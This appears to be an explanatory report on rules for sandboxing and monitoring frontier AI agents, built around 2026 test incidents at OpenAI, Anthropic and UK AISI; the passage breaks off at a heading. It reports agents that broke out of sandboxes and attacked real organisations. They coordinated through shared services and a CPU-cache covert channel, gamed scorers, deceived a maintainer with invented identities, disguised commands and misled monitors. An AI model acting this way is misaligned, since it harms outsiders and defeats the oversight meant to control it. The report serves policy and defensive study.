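# Rules and standards for isolating and monitoring frontier AI models

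## What isolation and monitoring mean, and who sets the rules

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run each model in a computing environment that limits what it can read, change or contact, which is called isolation or containment. Monitoring means that other software, and sometimes people, record and review what the model does so that they can stop actions outside its task. For years both were mainly internal engineering matters. Governments began to pay them much closer attention after the summer of 2026, when models from several developers reached outside systems during tests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's co-founder counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers had disclosed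 between July and October.

### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer surrounds it with software, called the harness, that turns some of this text into actions. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a terminal. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model writes another request. This continues until the model signals that it has finished or the harness cuts it off. The full record of a run is called its trajectory. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), joint guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), likewise defines an agent as at least one generative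 model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools and, in larger systems, several sub-agents that work together.

Every command an agent issues runs on some machine, and whoever picks the machine decides what the agent can access. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, publishes Inspect, a widely used test harness. According to *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect manual, the harness handles a model's tool calls in the same process that runs the test, but the shell commands and code behind those calls very often need a separate, isolated environment, called a sandbox.

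Developers need an isolated environment at three stages, for somewhat different reasons. In training, an agent attempts tasks many times while an automatic scorer grades each attempt, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high grade. An agent that finds the answer key on the internet also gets a high grade. A leak in a training environment can therefore harm whatever is outside it and also make the model more likely to search for leaks.

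Evaluators test for the worst a model can do. They may set it to break into practice networks, and they often want its refusals removed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that developers frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to the US government's testing centre. Without refusals, keeping the model away from real targets depends mostly on isolation. Models have also behaved in unintended ways without any hostile instruction. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's change history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key.

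In everyday use, the agent works on a customer's real files with real permissions. Strict isolation is hardest to maintain here because the agent needs that access to be useful. Anthropic groups the dangers by source: a user who directs the agent to do harm, a model that takes a harmful action nobody requested, and an outside attacker, who may hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service had become routine, though they would have refused to do so a year earlier.

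### One sandbox, barrier by barrier

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, shows the usual barriers in a fairly simple arrangement.

The first step is to separate the agent from the host machine by running its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel, files and list of running programs. Code that takes over the simulated computer still has to break out of it to reach the real one.

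The next barrier limits file access. The user picks a workspace folder, and the virtual machine can access only that folder and a settings folder on the disk. Access can be read-only, read and write, or read and write without permission to delete.

For the network, a filter passes traffic only to destinations on an allowlist and blocks the rest.

Finally, the user's passwords and keys stay in the host computer's own store. The virtual machine receives only a token with narrow permissions for one session, which the user can revoke separately. Because the passwords and keys never enter the sandbox, they can't leak from it, whether through a careless user, a model finding a workaround or an attacker.

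Each barrier depends on the others. An agent with unrestricted network access can send the contents of its workspace anywhere, and one with unrestricted access to the host's files may be able to edit the network filter's settings. Developers and evaluators divide the barriers differently. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), on an earlier sandbox for the company's coding agent, names two boundaries, files and network. UK AISI uses three axes for test environments: host, network and tooling. Tooling covers which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. A rule that requires only "isolation" does not specify which of these barriers a developer must build.

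### Monitoring as a second control

A sandbox needs openings because the agent has to reach the files it edits and usually some service on the network. The agent can still use those openings to delete the wrong document or send data to an approved address. Barriers also have faults. In Anthropic's products, the long-established isolation software held up, but a network filter the company wrote itself failed.

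Monitoring is meant to catch what isolation fails to stop. The monitor reads machine and network logs and the trajectory, which may include the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts). It can then raise an alarm or block an action before the harness runs it. The monitor may be a person or another model, and both miss things. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. By the company's own figures, the automated reviewer it built to relieve them catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run.

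Isolation and monitoring fail differently. A barrier that holds stops an action whatever its cause, while a monitor has a miss rate that someone must measure again whenever the model changes. The two controls also affect each other. Permission requests fell by 84% after Anthropic put its coding agent in a sandbox, because the agent could work freely inside the boundary. But isolation can also block monitoring. Corporate customers found that their security software could not detect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators fetch the logs afterwards, which it concedes is not live monitoring.

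Official knowledge of the subject is still limited. After three workshops and a literature review on how organisations monitor AI systems in use, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

### The other kind of sandbox

European law uses the word "sandbox" in an unrelated sense. Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, requires member states to set up "AI regulatory sandboxes", where a company develops and tests a new AI system for a limited time. A national authority supervises the work under a plan agreed with the company. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others.

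A regulatory sandbox does not have to restrict what a program can reach, so a product can go through one without being in a technical sandbox. Even the strictest technical sandbox gives its owner no legal relief. From here on, "sandbox" alone means the technical barrier.

### Kinds of rule and their force

The instruments that govern isolation and monitoring range from a company's internal commitments to requirements for government permission. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

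| Instrument | Who writes it | Example | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | A published safety framework | Loss of trust; the developer can also rewrite the policy |
| Voluntary guidance | Government agencies, such as NIST in the US and UK AISI | The US practices of October 2026 on agent incidents | No direct penalty |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies: ISO and IEC worldwide, CEN and CENELEC in Europe | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | Loss of a certificate, or of a contract that depends on it |
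| Code of practice | Experts whom a regulator convenes | The EU code for general-purpose AI models | The company must show in some other way that it obeys the law behind the code |
| Statute | A legislature | The EU AI Act; frontier AI laws in California and New York | Fines or other legal action |
| Licence | A regulator, under powers from a statute | No general licence for frontier models in the EU or the US | Operating without one is unlawful, and the regulator can withdraw it |

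In practice, laws can give legal weight to company policies and technical standards. California's statute makes a large developer liable for breaking its own published safety framework. In Europe, a company that follows a standard the European Commission has requested and accepted is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the AI Act. Voluntary guidance can also gain legal weight through the courts. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, predicts that the US practices of October 2026 will become the benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. No court ruling yet supports this prediction, but voluntary guidance has become a benchmark in negligence cases before.

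US state laws are less secure than their place in the table suggests. A White House fact sheet on an executive order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), announced a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a plan to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflict with federal policy.

On paper, the administration has also ruled out requiring a licence. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing or releasing models, as Eastern Mirror reported. Yet the government has held models back by other means. It imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos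 and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. US developers face no standing requirement to obtain permission, but the government has published no test for when it will step in.

### The bodies that write the rules

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes guidance that federal agencies and companies use widely. Its unit for advanced AI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit tests models under agreements with developers and had completed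 more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Edwards. Companies also contribute to its guidance through a NIST consortium that includes universities and other organisations. ExecutiveGov reported that the consortium's working group on agent monitoring and containment gave feedback on the October practices.

CAISI has no power to compel anyone, and Transformer pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to heed its findings. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its own offices. UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but Transformer credits it with more influence and notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's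 safety documents for their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

The European Commission, by contrast, proposes legislation, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt. Its AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. The Office also organised the drafting of the code of practice, so the same institution oversees the code and the penalties that back it.

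### Why US documents say "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official documents other than statutes. The order's stated reason is that current systems do more than imitate human intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial," Trump said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

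The order did not change the legal meaning, because it defines SI by the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, so the same US centre appears as CAISI in some texts and CAISSI in others. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. An "SI agent" in a NIST document, however, is an ordinary AI agent of the kind already in use.

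### What a rule has to settle

Whatever its legal form, a rule on isolation or monitoring has to specify what must be in place, how well it must work, and who checks. The US guidance on network access covers these unevenly. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist "where possible" and a monitored gateway for any traffic that an agent needs, but they set no figure for how many escape attempts the filter must stop or how quickly someone must notice one that succeeds. The agencies also advise developers to attack their own controls before relying on them and to bring in independent auditors. Because the guidance is voluntary, the developer decides whether to bring in an auditor and how much the auditor may see.

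## What failed in the tests of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI have published detailed accounts of agents that attacked real people's computer systems during tests in 2026. All of these tests measured how well a model can break into computers. Typically, the agent has to get into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, to prove it succeeded. The testers had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in released products, so only isolation and monitoring were left to protect outsiders.

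In the 2026 tests, OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier, Anthropic's agents ran behind a misconfigured one, and UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. At all three organisations, monitoring was either missing or too late to prevent the attacks. A rule that would have prevented one of these four failures would often have done nothing to prevent the others.

### A barrier that agents defeated

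The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet access, but OpenAI let them fetch the software packages they needed from an internal server that could contact outside sources.

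On 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the public internet. They found login details of Hugging Face users already exposed online and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the company, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied passwords for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used the accounts and software of customers at two other companies as staging posts. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

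Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release.

OpenAI also brought in outside investigators from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a second barrier that failed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the internet, but they all used the same package server. Some noticed traces of the others there and began to leave messages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are estimates, because the investigators had a few days to review an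 enormous amount of text and relied heavily on AI agents to read it.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that may have no solution. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the exercise. They didn't submit the flags, because they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. METR believes OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to get around.

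A rule on internet access in test environments would have to cover every shared service that the sandbox can reach. Simply forbidding access would have changed little, since OpenAI's agents had no direct access. The rule would also have to require more than one independent barrier, because repairing a single one may not be enough. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the package server. The company took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws it had found. Within two days of the new server's start, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. Someone at least as skilled as the model inside therefore has to attack the barriers before the test begins.

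### A network left open by mistake

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Four of the six runs hit the same target, so Anthropic counts them as one incident and the six runs as three.

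All of the incidents took place in or around test environments run with Irregular, an outside firm that supplies such environments to Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known about it.

In the first incident, the exercise involved a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its practice target, so it broke into the real company. It extracted passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model also deleted records.

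Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where most Python programmers get their software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it tried to find money for a phone number so it could register the email address. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from it to enter the company's database.

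In the third incident, an internal research model failed to reach its own target, then scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic's first review had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, the company found a fourth incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no other case as severe.

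The same partner built the tests in all four incidents, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a single problem in the supply chain for evaluations. The outlet had earlier counted three breaches at three labs that shared a vendor. If that is right, one contractor's mistakes can expose several developers at once.

Preventing these failures required checking before each run whether the machine could reach the internet, not building a stronger barrier. Anthropic concedes that such a check would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Requiring one would add little extra work, but the rule must apply to contractors as well as developers and name the company responsible. Otherwise each may assume that the other has done the check.

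### Internet access on purpose

UK AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two practice networks. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unrequested actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left notes offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

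The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect and that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure environment, which prevented it from doing damage. UK AISI had no technical barrier that would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

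Virtual machines separated the agents from UK AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out, so the test would have complied with a rule that covered only isolation. But UK AISI did not limit where the agents could go once they were online. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. A useful rule would require a named person to justify the access, restrict it to the destinations the task needs, and review the decision for each new model.

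UK AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it thought models already trained to behave safely didn't need the instruction. Anthropic's prompts similarly set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Written limits take little effort to add, but they work only if the model follows them.

### Alarms that came late or changed nothing

The time between an agent's first unauthorised action and its discovery ranged from about three days to about seven months.

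| Incident | When it happened | What led to its discovery | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | Hugging Face caught the attack; OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | 12 days from internet access to the link |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic's second search of its records, in August | 7 months |
| Three other Claude models | From April | Anthropic's first search, on 24 July | Up to 3 months |
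| UK AISI's tests | 25 to 28 July | A security alert about unusual outgoing traffic | 3 days |

Anthropic had transcripts of every run, but nobody examined them closely enough to find the intrusions until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic could not rely on the victims to detect the intrusions either. When it first published its findings, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

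Hugging Face noticed the attack and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. At that point it knew only that the attacker was an AI agent, not who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The connection to OpenAI's agents became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen login details in the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those logins.

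OpenAI had received several warnings by then. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July they found the much deeper break-in at the package server. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents got out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed these warnings or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

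A different group of agents had begun to attack OpenAI's own research systems before the final alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Even then, responders did not begin to stop the runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the company's security-monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account. UK AISI, by contrast, ended all its runs within an hour of its alert. The two situations differ in scale, but the comparison suggests that an agent can do a lot while people are still working out what an alert means.

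Anthropic would have complied with a rule requiring logs, and OpenAI with one requiring automatic alerts, but neither rule would have prevented the incidents because neither would have required anyone to read the logs promptly or stop a run. A monitoring rule therefore needs to set a deadline for review, list the findings that require a halt, and require someone on duty with the authority to order one.

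### Ordinary lapses or a new kind of risk

How far such rules need to go depends partly on what caused the incidents, which is disputed. One view is that they were ordinary security lapses. In July, Anthropic called its three cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the set-up than in the model's behaviour. Fortune (2026) similarly wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had simply been completing a task, and cited a Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion and thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The day after UK AISI published the report on its case, the programmer Simon Willison likewise wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

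Others see a new kind of risk. OpenAI described its incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot. Britain's AI minister told The Indian Express that the models in UK AISI's tests had taken "deliberate, deceptive actions".

A lot of evidence points to ordinary lapses. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended, and its models got into the three organisations with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI gave many agents the same login for the package server, and on 19 July some of them used a flaw in the operating system that was already public. A security auditor would object to both. The agents also did not seem to have ambitions of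 their own, since in every reported case they were trying to finish or cheat on the exercise they had been given.

But this explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even after recognising in their reasoning that it was outside their task. That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's account, published about a month before METR's findings.

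Anthropic has also retreated from its July explanation, which relied on Claude's statements in its chain of thought that the internet was part of the simulation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. Its researchers changed the evidence shown to the model in the transcripts and reran it from the same point. Mythos 5 kept attacking when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

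Opus 4.7 attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that it had no authorisation, so clearer instructions might have prevented that incident. The internal research model had seemed the most reassuring of the three because it stopped on its own, but it carried on in most of the reruns.

UK AISI's figures also help test the two readings, because all the agents in its tests had the same open access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. If open access alone explained the actions, they should have been spread more evenly across the models. Weaker models may have been unable to attempt anything similar, and many of the 19 actions belong to one long sequence, so the figures don't give a reliable rate for any model. Still, Mythos 5 also behaved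 worst in Anthropic's tests, which a different organisation had set up with a different fault.

UK AISI is more cautious than the minister. It says it cannot be certain when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, and that its evidence is mixed. Some of its prompts wrongly led agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution, which may have pushed them towards other methods. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

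The tests were unusual, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the incidents predict behaviour in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the company's commercial products. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Anthropic's newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Both results come from the developers, and Anthropic warns that a simulation may not predict how a model treats real systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a long-running model for internal work also encountered failures that earlier tests had not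 captured, and that the company paused access to the model.

The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI trained its research model during weeks when agents could already reach the internet and each other through the package server. The company later found that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure had increased during one of the model's training runs, in which they sometimes earned a high grade. An ordinary lapse in training probably helped produce the behaviour that later got past the barrier in testing.

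The main practical difference for rule-makers is in monitoring. Conventional security rules assume that an organisation can trust its own records, but the agents' behaviour in these tests gave reasons to doubt that. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that an agent had disguised a command it was running, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors read. METR published its findings before seeing that statement, and it is unclear from the two reports whether they refer to the same records. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that read the chain of thought after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they, like the model, accepted its repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

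## Isolation of training and test environments

The most detailed US advice on isolating frontier models is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of the advice on isolation is in the first stage. A week later OpenAI announced a stricter rule for itself, under which its frontier models train without live internet access.

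### The US guidance of October 2026

CAISSI, NIST's testing centre, developed the document with CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISSI drew on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, and on its own experience running secure tests of frontier models.

The agencies wrote the document mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision. As The Vanguard USA reported, CISA singled out unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards, a description that closely fits the internal research model in OpenAI's July incident. Companies that use agents may also apply the practices. The practices are voluntary, and the agencies say the document is not legal or compliance advice.

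The practices are meant to prevent and manage what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits or oversight set by its operator. According to National Law Review, "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker directed. If a hidden instruction in a web page causes an agent to delete files, the agencies do not treat that as primarily a control incident. This distinction matters more for reporting than for isolation, because a network filter blocks a forbidden connection regardless of what prompted it.

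A security vendor's co-founder objected in TechRadar that the agencies had written for the wrong people, because none of the organisations that agents hit in 2026 was training or evaluating an agent at the time, and the document gives them little to act on. The document is indeed aimed at organisations that train or evaluate agents. But the victims could not have known that a test was under way, and isolation by the testers would have protected them without any action of their own.

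National Law Review also wrongly calls the document the first government effort to address the risks of agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. That guidance concerned organisations that adopt agents, whereas the October practices concern those that train and test them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise SP 800-61 itself and may add a part on AI systems that cause harm through misuse, malfunction or unintended action.

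### What the agencies want in place before a run

The first recommendation is least privilege, an old principle of computer security. Each agent gets access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires, so an agent that leaves its task can do less damage. OpenAI's agents instead shared a login for their package server. An operator can't withdraw a shared login from one agent without cutting off the rest, and the server's records don't show which agent did what. The TechRadar article goes further than the agencies and recommends giving every agent its own narrow, short-lived credential that the operator can revoke.

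The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. The operator creates a machine for one run and destroys it afterwards, so that nothing an agent has changed or hidden on it carries over to the next run. This works only if the operator also destroys everything else the agent can write to. Deleting individual machines would not have removed the messages that OpenAI's agents left on a package server shared by many runs, or the accounts that one of UK AISI's agents left behind and later agents picked up.

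For this reason the agencies separately ask operators to find and restrict every means of persistence, meaning any way for an agent to restart itself or regain access later. Shared Context's *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a guide to scoring sandboxes, gives the example of a git hook, a script that runs automatically when a programmer performs certain actions on a code project. An agent can write one into a project folder that the sandbox shares with the host. The script remains after the operator destroys the sandbox, and it runs on the host the next time a programmer performs one of those actions.

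The agencies recommend a strict network allowlist, with any access the agent needs passing through a monitored gateway. The allowlist stops an agent from contacting or sending data to unapproved parties, and the gateway gives the operator a single place to inspect and cut off the remaining traffic. Because the allowlist blocks everything else by default, it also guards against mistakes. With one in place, the misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner would probably have left the test machines without network access.

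But the gateway is also the obvious target. OpenAI's package server was in effect a gateway, and the agents escaped through a flaw in it. An operator who follows this practice has to secure the gateway at least as well as the sandbox behind it.

The guidance gives particular attention to two channels. The first is copying the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside machine, the developer could not monitor the copy or switch it off. The second is unmonitored inference, which means running a model where no monitor records its inputs and outputs. An agent could use a second model in this way to plan or write code without its reviewers seeing. None of the summer's reported incidents involved stolen weights. But Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security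 risks* reported that an OpenAI agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached another company's chatbot in September.

The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and software flaws. They therefore want people and AI systems to attack the controls before an operator relies on them. They would use AI attackers only where an action outside the exercise couldn't harm critical systems, because a test of the sandbox could itself lead to an escape. Operators should also prepare ways to stop an agent quickly.

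The second preparation practice is organisational. It includes drills, a scale for the severity of incidents, a channel through which outsiders can report problems, and assessments of the organisation's controls by independent auditors and evaluators. Outsiders can question assumptions that the developer's own staff no longer notice, and can find flaws even after the developer has looked hard for them. In October, after OpenAI had spent months tightening its defences, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system, according to Singh in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

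Finally, organisations should carry out a structured risk assessment, and start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. This is meant to keep the decision away from a team that wants the results, and it makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody had decided. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, two days after discovering the break-in at the package server. If leadership approval had been required, someone senior would at least have had to consider the break-in first.

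One assessment can cover several runs. This is sensible for a developer that starts thousands of runs, but the developer could repeat UK AISI's mistake of continuing to rely on a judgement about weaker models. The summaries of the guidance do not mention any event, such as a new model or tool, that would cause an assessment to expire.

### OpenAI trains without the live internet

OpenAI added restrictions in steps, each after an earlier one had proved too weak. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It fairly soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each remaining workload to decide whether it could safely resume. The company says this work was very costly and delayed its research.

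According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time rather than for one task. It began separating riskier workloads from the internet and arranging its networks so that an agent that takes over one workload does not automatically gain wider access. The requirements also cover software that an agent could compromise through its outputs, such as a program that reads and grades its answers.

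These changes addressed the weaknesses that the July agents had used, but in September another agent exploited a misconfiguration and reached the outside chatbot. Most reports date this to 20 September, although Singh's report for Reuters gives 2 September. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that frontier training would take place without internet access.

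The agents keep their browsers, code environments and other tools. They use an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages instead of live websites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. They can still practise searching and reading, but no request reaches a real site. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI has surrounded this environment with containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring, so that an agent that gets through one barrier still faces another, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

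A large computing cluster is hard to cut off completely because its machines need services to report their performance, store logs and check who is logging in. OpenAI kept connections to such services after the Hugging Face attack, then used a vast amount of computing power to have its own agents attack the set-up. The agents found flaws that gave them limited internet access in almost every one of these services. OpenAI says it has since patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and told the vendors.

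A rule that only forbids internet access would miss connections to metrics and login services, which don't look like internet access to the people who run them and aren't part of any agent's task. A more useful rule would require the developer to list every connection that leaves the environment, give the reason for each, and show that someone has tested it by attacking it.

The agents also broke out of the virtual machines that separated them from their hosts, through flaws that OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed. In another experiment, OpenAI asked agents on separate virtual machines to exchange secrets without a network connection. They used the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One agent pushed selected data out of the cache, and another timed how long the data took to reload, reading slow and fast loads as two different signals. The Vanguard USA's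 *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which relays The Verge's account, reports that the agents agreed on a protocol and exchanged made-up secrets without sharing files.

A channel through a shared cache does not by itself give agents access to the internet, but it could let them coordinate, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Placing agents on separate processors would remove the shared cache but use the hardware less efficiently. OpenAI instead added checks for this kind of communication to its monitoring.

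OpenAI's rule is stricter than the October guidance, which permits internet access through an allowlist, but it is narrower because it binds one company and covers training. OpenAI calls the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". This leaves some tests unaccounted for, and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. The company says it will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not described those safeguards, so outsiders cannot judge when it has met this condition.

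Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks earlier, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. Two competitors thus adopted similar restrictions within a month, though no law required it. The burden may discourage others. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres (physically disconnecting them from outside networks) would involve heavy overhead.

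### The UK institute's new arrangements

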